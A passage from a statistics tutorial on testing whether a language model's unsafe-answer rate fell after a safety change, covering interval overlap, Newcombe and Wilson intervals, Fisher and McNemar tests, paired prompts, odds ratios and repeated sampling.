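| 10 to 1 | 2.15 | 0.032 |

If two models have the same unsafe rate, their standard errors have a ratio of 5 to 1 only when one model answered 25 times as many prompts as the other, so most safety comparisons are near the top of the table. The two methods agree exactly when one standard error is zero, as when a developer compares an unsafe rate with a fixed number, such as a release threshold of 10%.

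The next table keeps the "before" result at 36 out of 300 (Wilson interval 8.8% to 16.2%) and varies the number of unsafe answers after the change.

| Unsafe answers after | Wilson interval | Intervals | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4.9–10.9% | overlap | 1.93 | 0.053 |
| 21 | 4.6–10.5% | overlap | 2.09 | 0.037 |
| 18 | 3.8–9.3% | overlap | 2.57 | 0.010 |
| 17 | 3.6–8.9% | overlap | 2.73 | 0.006 |
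| 16 | 3.3–8.5% | separate | 2.90 | 0.004 |
| 12 | 2.3–6.9% | separate | 3.61 | 0.0003 |

The test gives a significant reduction at 21 unsafe answers or fewer, but the intervals separate only at 16 or fewer. From 17 to 21, a reader who relies on overlap misses a significant reduction. At 12, both methods show a reduction, and the evidence is far stronger than the 5% level requires.

### Estimating the p-value from the overlap

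Cumming proposes a way to get more out of a published chart than "overlap" or "no overlap". It compares the length of the overlap with the length of an interval's arm, which is the distance from the observed rate to one end. If the two arms that overlap differ in length, the reader uses their average. For independent samples, the benchmarks are:

- an overlap of one full arm means p is about 0.2
- an overlap of half an arm means p is about 0.05
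- intervals that just touch mean p is about 0.01
- a gap of half an arm means p is about 0.001

These figures are rounded and slightly cautious. With equal standard errors, an overlap of half an arm gives p = 0.038, and p reaches 0.05 at 0.59 of an arm. The running example gives similar values. With 21 unsafe answers after the change, the overlap is 0.50 of an arm and p is 0.037. With 22, the overlap is 0.61 of an arm and p is 0.053. The developer's actual result, 18 unsafe answers, has an overlap of only 0.15 of an arm.

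Unsafe rates are proportions, and their intervals are asymmetric. Cumming also tested the benchmarks on pairs of proportions, using Wilson intervals, sample sizes from 2 to 100,000 and proportions from 0 to 1. The p-value was nearly always between 0.025 and 0.05 when the overlap was half an arm, and between 0.004 and 0.01 when the intervals just touched. The benchmarks failed in many cases where one of the overlapping arms was more than twice as long as the other.

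They also apply only to 95% intervals. Some charts show bars of one standard error on each side, which look the same but are about half as long. When two such bars just touch, the p-value is about 0.16, so a gap between standard-error bars doesn't establish a difference.

### What separate intervals guarantee

So far the samples have been independent. In safety evaluations they often aren't, because both models answer the same prompts. The standard error of the difference then depends on r, the correlation between the two observed rates:

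SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r SE₁SE₂)

The standard error of the difference is largest when the correlation between the two estimates, r, is −1, where it equals SE₁ + SE₂. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the estimates differ by more than 1.96(SE₁ + SE₂), and therefore by more than 1.96 standard errors of the difference whatever r is. Wright, Klein and Wieczorek (2019) give this proof for both independent and correlated estimates in *A Primer on Visualizations for Comparing Populations*. Checking for overlap thus amounts to testing the difference while assuming the worst possible correlation.

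Testing both models on the same prompts usually makes r positive, since a prompt dangerous for one model tends to be dangerous for the other. The overlap rule is then even stricter. If the standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, touching intervals have z = 3.92 and a p-value below 0.0001. In the running example, r = 0.5 would raise z from about 2.6 to 3.6 without changing either interval. Cumming's benchmarks don't work for correlated samples because the two models' intervals contain no information about r. The guarantee for non-overlapping intervals still holds, but overlapping ones provide very little information. An evaluator with both models' answers can use a paired comparison instead.

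The proof above used symmetric intervals, but similar reasoning works for Wilson intervals. For any rate p in the gap between the two intervals, the "before" result is more than 1.96 standard errors above p and the "after" result is more than 1.96 below it, with both standard errors calculated at p. The observed difference is therefore more than 1.96 times the sum of the two standard errors.

Another argument doesn't need standard errors. Suppose the developer claims a reduction whenever the "after" interval lies entirely below the "before" interval. If the "before" interval's lower limit is at or below the true "before" rate, and the "after" interval's upper limit is at or above the true "after" rate, then the true rate fell. So the claim can be false only if at least one of these limits is wrong. If each is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, the chance of a false claim is at most 2.5% + 2.5%,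 or 5%. This limit, called a union bound, holds whether or not the two evaluations are independent.

The 5% bound is a worst case. When the samples are independent, the standard errors are equal and the change has no effect, separate intervals wrongly indicate a reduction only about 0.3% of the time. The 5% bound applies only to claims of a reduction. If the developer would also announce an increase, all four interval limits matter and the bound is 10%.

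### When the guarantee fails

The union bound requires intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time and miss it on each side at most 2.5% of the time. For independent prompts with one answer each, Clopper–Pearson intervals meet this condition exactly and Wilson intervals meet it approximately. Intervals from any formula can fail to meet it if the prompts are related, the judge is biased or the results are selectively reported.

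The 5% cap on false claims of a reduction doesn't hold for Wald intervals when unsafe answers are rare, because the intervals that miss the true rate then lie below it and can make a reduction appear where there is none. With 300 prompts and a true rate of 1%, the cap rises to about 20%.

Suppose a developer finds 4 unsafe answers out of 300 before a change and none out of 300 after it. The Wald intervals, 0.04% to 2.6% and 0% to 0%, do not overlap. But if the change had no effect, each of the four unsafe answers was about equally likely to occur in either run. The chance that all four would occur in the same run is about 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight, and an exact test gives p = 0.12. The Wilson intervals, 0.5% to 3.4% and 0% to 1.3%, do overlap.

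Lo (1994), in *Level of Significance and Power of Two Commonly Used Procedures*, found the same weakness in simulations for fisheries research. For each setting, Lo drew 1,000 pairs of samples from identical populations and counted how often the 95% intervals failed to overlap. For normally distributed data, this happened about 0.5% of the time, close to the theoretical figure. For counts of rare events, it happened 6% of the time on average. It was most common when samples were small and events few, so the overlap rule is no longer strict in those conditions.

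An example from GraphPad, a statistics software company, seems to contradict the guarantee even without rare events. One sample has 10 observations with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other has 100 observations with mean 3 and standard deviation 10. Their intervals don't overlap, but the p-value is 0.35. That p-value matches a test that assumes both groups have the same spread, so it applies the large group's spread to the small group as well. A test that uses each group's own standard error, as the intervals do, gives a p-value of about 0.005. The guarantee holds only when the test and the intervals use compatible standard errors.

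### Overlap is not evidence of no change

Schenker and Gentleman showed mathematically that, for large independent samples, the overlap method is less likely than the standard test to find a difference when there is none, but more likely to miss a real one.

Checking for overlap loses a lot of statistical power in an evaluation of the developer's size. Suppose the safety change lowers the unsafe rate from 12% to 6%, and the developer tests 300 prompts before the change and a different 300 after it. The standard test would detect the reduction about 73% of the time, but the intervals would separate only about 44% of the time, so they would more often overlap even though the unsafe rate had halved. The developer would need more prompts to make up the lost power.

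Lo gives a real example from research on anchovies. Fish that matured in a laboratory produced an average of 8,910 eggs per batch (interval 7,700 to 10,120), and fish from the sea produced an average of 6,800 (interval 5,650 to 7,950). The intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference (441 to 3,779 eggs) excludes zero. Wright and colleagues found a similar case in US census data on travel times to work. The 90% intervals for Colorado and Michigan overlap, although the difference between the states is significant at the 10% level.

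In safety work, this error can hide a rise in the unsafe rate. If the running example were reversed, so that the old model gave 18 unsafe answers and the new one gave 36, the same two intervals would still overlap. A developer who reported "no significant increase" because of that overlap would be wrong, since the p-value is 0.01 and the observed unsafe rate has doubled.

Even when the difference is tested correctly, a p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the unsafe rate stayed the same. With 22 unsafe answers after the change, p is 0.053 and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from roughly zero to 9.4 percentage points, so the result is compatible with anything from no effect to a fall of about three-quarters from the original 12%.

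A related error is to compare two p-values instead of two rates. Suppose the developer tries two safety changes, A and B, against the same baseline of 36 unsafe answers out of 300. Change A leaves 18 unsafe answers (p = 0.01), and change B leaves 24 (p = 0.10). Comparing 18 with 24 directly gives p = 0.34, so the data provide little evidence that the two changes differ. The developer therefore shouldn't report that A works and B doesn't, or that A is better than B.

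Statistics Done Wrong's *When differences in significance aren’t significant differences* points out that two equally effective drugs can easily produce this pattern when power is low, and recommends comparing the drugs directly. It says a huge proportion of neuroscience papers make this mistake.

### Intervals designed for comparison

If readers will compare intervals by eye anyway, one solution is to draw them shorter than 95% intervals so that the overlap rule works. When the standard errors are equal, each interval should extend 1.96/√2, or about 1.39, standard errors on either side of its estimate, which makes it an 83.4% confidence interval. Two such intervals that just touch correspond to p = 0.05.

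At this level, the developer's Wilson intervals are 9.6% to 14.8% before the change and 4.4% to 8.2% after it. They do not overlap, which agrees with the test.

*Making the Error Bar Overlap Myth a Reality* (Corotto, 2020) credits the statistician John Tukey with the underlying idea, which is to give each estimate half the distance at which two estimates count as different. Others have since reinvented it several times under different names. Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003) studied the method with algebra and simulations, and recommend it where no standard test exists. Their example compares effective doses estimated from two separate regressions. In simulations with skewed data, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that 84% intervals came closest to a 5% test in almost every scenario, and that 94% intervals came closest to a 1% test.

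The right confidence level depends on the ratio of the two standard errors. Maghsoodloo and Huang give 83.4% for equal standard errors, 85.6% for a ratio of 2 to 1 and 90.4% for 5 to 1. Using 83.4% intervals at a ratio of 5 to 1 gives a false-alarm rate of about 10% instead of 5%. The developer's data have a ratio of 1.4 to 1, for which the right level is 83.9%, so the error from using 83.4% is negligible.

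Correlation between the two estimates matters more. *Confidence intervals for dependent data* (Afshartous and Preston, 2010) extends the method to this case. If two models answer the same prompts, and their estimates have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the right level is only about 67%, so 83.4% intervals would still be too strict.

With more than two models, there may be no single confidence level that suits every pair. A common compromise is to choose a level that gives the intended false-alarm rate on average across pairs. Wright and colleagues do this for three US states with a target of 10%, and the rates for the three pairs are 8.0%, 10.7% and 11.9%.

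Armstrong and Poirier (2025), in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, propose running every pairwise test first, then searching for a confidence level at which interval overlap matches the test results. They applied this to an experiment on political bias with 30 comparisons of interest. Checking whether 95% intervals overlapped gave the wrong answer for 7 of them, while any level between 81.7% and 86.3% reproduced all 30 test results. The usual 84% happened to work, although the theoretical false-alarm rate for individual comparisons ranged from 4.7% to 7.9%. When no level matches every test, their method identifies the pairs for which the chart is misleading.

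*When (not) to trust the overlap in confidence intervals* argues that the assumptions behind 83.4% intervals fail in most social science applications, and that the method can be used to manipulate evidence deliberately. It recommends charts that show the significance of each pairwise difference next to the estimates.

Cumming objects that readers expect 95% intervals and will mistake the shorter ones for them. In the running example, they would think the unsafe rate after the change was at most 8.2%, when the 95% upper limit is 9.3%, so they would underestimate how high the unsafe rate could be. Wright and colleagues describe a chart that avoids this mistake by drawing both intervals on the same bar, with an inner section for comparisons and an outer one for the precision of each estimate.

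For a single before-and-after comparison, special intervals add little, because the evaluator can report the difference with its own interval. For example, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, reports an interval for the average paired difference with each paired test by default.

### Is the overlap rule useful as a strict screen?

Some researchers use the rule knowing that it is conservative. *Short- and medium-term cost effects of non-indicated thyroid diagnostics* uses German health insurance data to compare the costs of two patient groups over 20 quarters. It treats non-overlapping intervals as a quick visual sign of a real difference, explains that this is stricter than a t-test, and gives the formal tests in an appendix.

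There are reasonable arguments for such a screen. A reader often has only the published intervals and doesn't know whether two models answered the same prompts, but separate intervals support a claimed reduction whatever the correlation between the results. The screen's strictness also gives some protection when a developer tries many changes. In 20 independent evaluations of changes that do nothing, the standard test has about a 40% chance of showing at least one false reduction. With the overlap rule and equal standard errors, the chance is about 5%.

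But the amount of protection depends on the ratio of the standard errors and on the correlation, neither of which the developer chose with a false-alarm rate in mind. A developer who wants stronger evidence can test the difference at a threshold of 0.01 or 0.005, which keeps the false-alarm rate fixed and makes full use of a paired comparison.

*On The Misuse Of Confidence Intervals For Two Means* (Ryan and Leadbetter, 2002) calls comparing individual intervals an incorrect procedure for judging significance. Schenker and Gentleman would allow it only if the analyst knows its deficiencies and lacks the information for a better test. That information is usually available for unsafe rates, since a test of independent samples needs only the two unsafe counts and the two numbers of prompts.

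## Which test or interval should be used for the difference?

The choice depends mainly on whether the two models answered the same prompts. If the developer used different prompts before and after the safety change, the fall from 36 unsafe answers to 18 gives a p-value of 0.010 to 0.015, depending on the test. If both models answered the same 300 prompts, the p-value can range from below 0.0001 to 0.02, depending on which prompts got unsafe answers each time.

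### Different prompts, or only the published totals

The two-proportion test treats the two runs as independent samples. If the change had no effect, both runs share one unsafe rate, and the best estimate of it is the combined rate, p̄ = 54/600 = 9%. The test divides the observed gap by the standard error at that rate:

z = (p̂₁ − p̂₂)/√(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The standard error is 2.34 percentage points, so z is 2.57 and the p-value is 0.010. Like the Wald interval, the test relies on the normal approximation.

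Fisher's exact test avoids that approximation. It takes the total of 54 unsafe answers as fixed and calculates exactly how often a random split of the 600 answers into two equal halves would put 36 or more of the unsafe ones in either half. This happens 1.5% of the time, so p = 0.015.

Neither p-value gives the size of the reduction, which needs an interval for the difference. The Wald version is 6.0 ± 1.96 × 2.32 points, or 1.4 to 10.6. The medical statistician Robert Newcombe proposed a better one in 1998, which combines the two Wilson intervals. If these run from l₁ to u₁ before the change and from l₂ to u₂ after it, the limits for the reduction are

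lower = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)

upper = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) + √((u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²)

The smallest plausible reduction combines a low "before" rate with a high "after" rate, so the lower limit of Newcombe's interval for the reduction uses the lower arm of the first interval and the upper arm of the second. In the running example, these arms are 3.2 and 3.3 points long. The square root of the sum of their squares is 4.6, and subtracting this from the observed reduction of 6.0 points gives a lower limit of 1.4 points. Combining the other two arms, 4.2 and 2.2 points long, in the same way and adding the result to 6.0 gives an upper limit of 10.7 points.

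*Confidence intervals*, an online statistics text, calls this the "square-and-add method" and notes that it gives the Wald interval when used with Wald limits. The improvement over the Wald interval therefore comes entirely from the Wilson limits. Newcombe compared eleven methods, mostly on samples of 5 to 50. According to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, square-and-add with Wilson limits had better coverage than any of the simple alternatives, although the comparison included no exact method.

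A Bayesian comparison gives the probability that the unsafe rate fell. With a uniform prior on each rate, the posteriors are Beta(37, 265) before the change and Beta(19, 283) after it. A program draws a few thousand pairs of rates from these posteriors and counts how often the second rate is lower, which is 99.5% of the time for the developer's data. The same draws give a 95% interval of 1.4 to 10.6 percentage points for the reduction, and a probability of about 90% that the rate fell by at least 3 points. Bowyer and colleagues regard probabilities like these as a key benefit of the Bayesian approach, because they can't be obtained from p-values and confidence intervals.

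It is easy to read too much into these probabilities. If the first run has one unsafe answer in 300 and the second has none, the calculation gives a 75% probability that the rate fell, even though the runs differ by only one answer. A 95% threshold is also less strict than the usual two-sided 5% test, because it allows a 5% chance of error in one direction instead of 2.5%. The matching threshold is 97.5%.

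### What changes when unsafe answers are rare

The choice among these methods hardly matters with 36 and 18 unsafe answers, but it matters more when the counts are small. The last column is for a model that gives no unsafe answers to 300 prompts after the change. It shows the fewest unsafe answers the model must have given to 300 different prompts before the change for each method to indicate a reduction.

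| Method | Result for 36 and 18 | Fewest unsafe answers needed against 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-proportion test, p below 0.05 | p = 0.010 | 4 |
| Newcombe's interval excludes zero | 1.4–10.7 points | 5 |
| Bayesian probability above 97.5% | 99.5% | 5 |
| Fisher's exact test, p below 0.05 | p = 0.015 | 6 |
| Wilson intervals do not overlap | overlap | 8 |

The two-proportion test is too lax when one run has 4 unsafe answers and the other has none. It gives p = 0.045, while Fisher's test gives 0.12. Its overall false-alarm rate is still acceptable, at just under 5% when the true unsafe rate is 1% in both runs, because the test is stricter at other small totals of unsafe answers. But that average doesn't justify relying on the test when a developer has seen only four unsafe answers in all.

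Fisher's test, by contrast, is too strict, and the overlap rule is even stricter. In the same situation, with a true unsafe rate of 1% in both runs, Fisher's test has a false-alarm rate of only about 1%, so it misses real reductions that a test with an actual false-alarm rate of 5% would find.

Textbooks often recommend Fisher's test when any expected count is below 5. psiaims' *Confidence intervals for Proportions*, a guide to statistical software, traces this convention to a time when the Wald method was the only alternative, and says there is no need to switch methods according to the data. One compromise is the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives p = 0.010 for the running example and needs 5 unsafe answers against none to reach significance at the 5% level. Its false-alarm rate can exceed 5%, but *The McNemar test for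 binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports that this happens rarely and by a small amount.

A test and an interval can lead to different conclusions near the significance threshold. With 4 unsafe answers in one group and none in the other, the two-proportion test finds a significant difference, but Newcombe's interval includes zero. To make the two match, a developer can use Mee's interval, which contains exactly the differences that a test of the same type would not reject. psiaims' *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* lists several packages that compute it.

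Bowyer and colleagues tested comparisons of this kind in simulations like those they ran for single rates. When the datasets were small, the normal-approximation interval for the difference contained the true value far less often than its nominal confidence level. Intervals based on Fisher's test, which are for the odds ratio rather than the difference, always reached nominal coverage but were much too wide. With 3 questions, 43.5% of them were infinitely wide, and with 100 questions, 1.9% still were. Bayesian intervals had close to nominal coverage at every dataset size.

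The statistician Patricia Altham showed in 1969 that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors. The analysis starts by assuming that the first model is perfect and the second is as bad as possible, so the data must outweigh both assumptions to show that the first model is worse.

The problems shown in these simulations matter most for small tests and rare events. With 300 prompts and 18 or more unsafe answers in each run, the Wald, Newcombe and Bayesian intervals differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that Newcombe's interval improves on the normal approximation, but they prefer the Bayesian interval because it is easier to program. Newcombe's interval is a good default for published totals because it needs only two counts and two sample sizes. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National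 Examination* uses it to compare model accuracy on exams from different years, where the questions differ.

### When both models answer the same prompts

Developers usually run the same test set before and after a change. They can then compare the two answers to each prompt, which gives a 2×2 table. Suppose the developer's results look like this:

| | Unsafe after | Safe after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
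| Unsafe before | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| Safe before | 4 | 260 | 264 |
| Total | 18 | 282 | 300 |

Twenty-six prompts are discordant, meaning that one answer was unsafe and the other safe. Of these, 22 had an unsafe answer only before the change and 4 only after it. The 14 prompts with two unsafe answers count once in each total and cancel out of the difference, so 36 − 18 equals 22 − 4. The 260 prompts with two safe answers add to neither total.

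McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the discordant prompts. If the change had no effect, each of these prompts was equally likely to be unsafe before or after it. The exact version of the test therefore calculates how often 26 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 4. Of the 67,108,864 possible sequences, 17,902 have four heads or fewer, a probability of 0.00027. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits the other way gives p = 0.0005.

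The normal approximation to the test is just as short. With b prompts unsafe only before and c unsafe only after,

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

which is 18/√26, or 3.53, and p = 0.0004.

The same totals can give weaker evidence. In the right-hand column below, the model still gives 36 unsafe answers before the change and 18 after it, but the 18 are mostly to different prompts from the 36.

| | Mostly the same prompts fail | Mostly different prompts fail |
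|---|---|---|
| Unsafe both times | 14 | 2 |
| Unsafe only before | 22 | 34 |
| Unsafe only after | 4 | 16 |
| Safe both times | 260 | 248 |
| Exact McNemar test | p = 0.0005 | p = 0.015 |
| 95% interval for the reduction | 2.7–9.3 points | 1.4–10.6 points |

In the second case, the change removed 34 of the 36 original failures, but 16 new ones appeared. The net fall is still 18, but it comes from 50 discordant prompts instead of 26, and a gap that large between heads and tails is more likely in 50 coin tosses than in 26. The evidence is no stronger than it would be with two separate sets of prompts. Some of the new failures may come from random variation in the answers rather than from the change, and one answer per prompt is not enough to tell.

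A reader who knows only the totals and that both runs used the same prompts can still put limits on the p-value. The evidence is weakest if no prompt was unsafe in both runs. The discordant prompts then split 36 to 18, and p = 0.02. The evidence is strongest if all 18 remaining failures were among the original 36, which makes the split 18 to 0 and p = 0.000008. The developer's reduction is significant in either case.

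For other totals, the totals alone don't determine whether the difference is significant. With 36 unsafe answers before and 22 after, the two-proportion test gives p = 0.053. If 16 prompts were unsafe both times, the discordant prompts split 20 to 6 and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.009. If no prompt was unsafe both times, the split is 36 to 22 and p is about 0.09. Publishing the four counts of the 2×2 table, or at least the two discordant ones, removes this ambiguity.

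### Is the exact McNemar test too strict?

Like the Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact McNemar test tends to be stricter than its nominal level implies. Fagerland and colleagues calculated the false-alarm rates of several versions of the McNemar test in 9,595 settings with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The normal approximation's rate averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the settings, but never exceeded 5.4%.

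The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every setting. Its p-value is the exact two-sided p-value minus the probability of the observed split. For the developer's 22 and 4, this gives 0.0003 instead of 0.0005.

The choice of test can determine whether a closer result counts as significant. Fagerland and colleagues give the example of 161 myeloma patients assessed before and after an additional treatment. Sixteen patients had a complete response only afterwards and six only before. The exact test gives p = 0.053, the mid-p test 0.035 and the normal approximation 0.033. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test in any situation. They advise against ever reporting either the exact test or the approximation with a "continuity correction", an adjustment that brings its p-value closer to the exact test's.

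Evaluation papers often use the exact test anyway. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts for classifying documents, uses it because some of the discordant counts were small. The software library *evalci* uses it for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the continuity-corrected approximation otherwise. With 26 discordant prompts, the approximation gives p = 0.0009, about twice the exact value. The exact test guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5%, so it is defensible for a safety claim, provided the developer doesn't treat a p-value just above 0.05 as evidence that nothing changed.

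### The interval for a paired difference

The simplest interval for the paired reduction is again a Wald interval. Each prompt gets a score of 1 if it was unsafe only before, −1 if it was unsafe only after, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the reduction, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

For 22 and 4 discordant prompts out of 300, the paired standard error is √(26 − 1.08)/300, or 1.66 points. The 95% interval is 6.0 ± 3.3, or 2.7 to 9.3 points. The unpaired standard error was 2.32 points, so matching the answers prompt by prompt cut the variance almost in half. The developer would have needed about 585 prompts per run to get the same precision from two separate sets of prompts.

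Miller explains where this gain comes from. Let x_A and x_B be the probabilities that models A and B give an unsafe answer to the same prompt. The variance of the paired difference is

unpaired variance − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/n

where the covariance measures how far the two models find the same prompts dangerous. The random draws of the answers add nothing to the covariance because the two models draw independently. Pairing therefore removes only the luck of which prompts were in the test, and only to the extent that the models agree on which are dangerous.

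An analyst without the individual answers can get the same result from the two separate standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores, using the earlier formula for correlated samples. The correlation is 0.51 in the running example. It is close to zero in the version where the models fail on mostly different prompts, and pairing gains nothing there. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models and calls the gain a "free" reduction in variance. When two models have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, apparently because of an arithmetic error). Miller recommends that technical reports publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation.

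The paired Wald interval is unreliable when there are few discordant prompts. If there are none, its width is zero. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, calculated the interval's coverage in 9,100 settings with 10 to 100 pairs. Coverage averaged only 85%, and it was close to zero in the worst settings, where discordant pairs were very unlikely. Even with 1,000 to 100,000 pairs, coverage fell as low as 40% in settings with few discordant pairs.

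Newcombe's best simple alternative extends the square-and-add method. Under each square root it subtracts a term for the correlation, so the lower limit becomes

(p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² − 2φ(p̂₁ − l₁)(u₂ − p̂₂) + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)

where φ is the correlation in the 2×2 table, reduced slightly as a precaution. The upper limit changes in the same way. Coverage averaged 96.7% and never fell below 90%. For the developer's table φ is 0.49 and the interval is 2.7 to 9.6 points, almost the same as the Wald interval.

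Despite its name, the "exact" conditional interval also performs badly, with average coverage of only 78% in Newcombe's study. It puts a Clopper–Pearson interval around the share of discordant prompts that were unsafe before (22 of 26), then converts that into an interval for the difference, here 2.6 to 7.9 points. The upper limit is too low because the method treats the number of discordant prompts as fixed at 26, when another set of 300 prompts could easily contain more.

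Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons, usually with positive correlations. In small datasets, every non-Bayesian interval they tried had coverage well below its nominal level. They recommend a Bayesian model that includes the correlation, and consider the simpler unpaired one a reasonable substitute. The paired normal-approximation interval performed about as well as the Bayesian one when both models had the same true rate, but fell behind as the rates moved apart. Its low coverage therefore affects estimates of the size of a reduction more than the risk of claiming a reduction where none exists.

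### Using an unpaired test on paired results

When a report gives only totals, readers have to use a test for independent samples even if both models answered the same prompts. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* calls such a test "both invalid and less powerful". The test is usually conservative. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, its false-alarm rate at the 5% level is about 0.6%. A significant result is therefore safe to accept as long as the correlation isn't negative, but a non-significant result is only weak evidence that the models have similar unsafe rates.

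The case study in *evalci* relies on this reasoning when it re-examines a published ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Only the overall scores were public, so the paper used an unpaired test. After correction for the 36 possible pairs of models, the test found no significant difference in 3 of the 8 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking. The paper treats 3 as an upper limit because some questions are harder for every model, so a paired test would probably find more of the differences significant.

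### When is a one-sided test legitimate?

All the p-values so far are two-sided, so they count large changes in either direction. A one-sided test for a reduction counts only decreases, which halves the p-value when the test is symmetric. The one-sided p-value is 0.005 for the two-proportion test and 0.0003 for the exact McNemar test.

A one-sided test is legitimate if the developer chose the direction before seeing the results and would treat an increase in unsafe answers the same way as no change. The second condition is hard to meet in safety work, because a safety change that makes a model more dangerous is an important finding. Switching to a one-sided test is most tempting when the two-sided p-value is just above the threshold. With 36 unsafe answers before and 22 after, for example, the two-sided p-value is 0.053 and the one-sided p-value is 0.027. A developer who picks the direction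 after looking at the data and still uses the 5% threshold has a false-alarm rate of 10%.

One-sided tests are appropriate for showing that a model has not become much worse. Suppose a developer updates a model to make it more helpful and wants to rule out a rise of 3 percentage points or more in its unsafe rate. The developer fixes this margin in advance and checks whether the upper end of the 95% interval for the rise is below it. This corresponds to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test.

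Suppose the old and new models each give 18 unsafe answers to 300 prompts. If they answered different prompts, Newcombe's interval for the rise is −3.9 to 3.9 points, so the test fails. If they answered the same prompts and 12 prompts drew unsafe answers from both, the paired version of the interval is −2.6 to 2.6 points, so the test succeeds. An ordinary test for a difference would give a p-value of 1 in both cases, which doesn't indicate how large a rise the data can exclude.

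### Difference, risk ratio or odds ratio?

Besides the absolute difference of 6 percentage points, the developer can report one of two ratios. The risk ratio is 6%/12%, or 0.5, and is the share of the original unsafe answers that remains. The odds of an unsafe answer are the number of unsafe answers divided by the number of safe ones, so the odds ratio is (18/282)/(36/264), or 0.47.

The absolute difference is the most useful figure for estimating harm if the prompts resemble real use. Test prompts are usually far more dangerous than ordinary traffic, so the 6-point difference will not carry over to deployment. The risk ratio might, if the change removes the same share of failures everywhere, but we can't check that assumption with this test. The estimated halving is also imprecise. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% interval for the ratio is 0.29 to 0.86, a relative reduction of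 14% to 71%. For the paired table with 26 discordant prompts, the interval is 0.34 to 0.74.

The odds ratio is convenient in regression models, and it shows an equally strong effect whether one counts safe or unsafe answers. The risk ratio does not. When the unsafe rate fell from 12% to 6%, the risk ratio was 0.5 for unsafe answers but only 1.07 for safe ones, whose share rose from 88% to 94%. NCSS's *Two Proportions* notes that the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when events are rare. At higher rates, the odds ratio exaggerates the change. A fall from 60% to 30% has a risk ratio of 0.5 but an odds ratio of 0.29, and a reader who mistook the odds ratio for the risk ratio would think the unsafe rate had fallen by 71%.

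Paired data have their own odds ratio, the ratio of the two discordant counts. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to measure how extra instructions affect a model's success on 164 programming problems. For the developer's table it is 22/4, or 5.5, with an exact interval of 1.9 to 22. A prompt whose label changed was 5.5 times as likely to go from unsafe to safe as the reverse. The unsafe rate only halved, so the new model is not 5.5 times safer. The ratio leaves out the 14 prompts that stayed unsafe, so it can be large even when most failures remain.

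### Software

Most of these calculations take one line of code. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) runs the exact McNemar test with SciPy's binomial test, which for the developer's data is `binomtest(22, 26, 0.5)`. Bowyer and colleagues provide a Python library, bayes_evals, for the Bayesian comparisons, and *evalci* runs paired tests on tables of individual results.

In R, the ratesci package covers differences, risk ratios and odds ratios for both independent and paired data, and DescTools computes Newcombe's interval for independent samples. According to psiaims' *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, the main procedure for paired data in SAS, a commercial package, runs the McNemar test but gives no matching interval, so users need a separate macro to report the size of the change.

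## What does asking each prompt several times add?

A developer with only 300 prompts can still collect more data by sampling several answers to each one. Suppose that after the safety change the developer collects five answers per prompt, 1,500 in all, and the judge labels 90 of them unsafe. The unsafe rate is still 6%, and the standard error falls only from 1.37 to about 1.13 percentage points. Treating the 1,500 answers as if they came from 1,500 different prompts would give a standard error of 0.61, which is far too small.

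The unsafe answers might fall on the prompts like this:

| Unsafe answers out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 264 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

For 270 of the 300 prompts, all five answers got the same label, so the four extra answers mostly had the same label as the first. Labels varied between answers for only 30 prompts.

### How much the standard error shrinks

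Repeats reduce only the within-prompt variance, the part that comes from the random draw of the answers. If a prompt gets an unsafe answer with probability x, the average of K independent answers to it has mean x and variance x(1 − x)/K. The probability x still differs from prompt to prompt by as much as before, so the between-prompt variance stays the same. With n prompts and K answers to each,

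variance of the unsafe rate = (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance/K)/n

As K grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the variance approaches the between-prompt variance divided by n. More repeats cannot reduce the variance below that, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts:

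ρ = between-prompt variance/(between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance)

It is 0 if every prompt is equally dangerous and 1 if each prompt always gets the same label. Compared with one answer per prompt, K answers multiply the variance by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

so repeats can remove at most a share 1 − ρ of it.

Miller considers a case where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-prompt variance is then 1/12 and the within-prompt variance is 1/6, so ρ is one third. Two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and six cut it by five-ninths. The reduction cannot exceed two-thirds, however many answers are collected per prompt.

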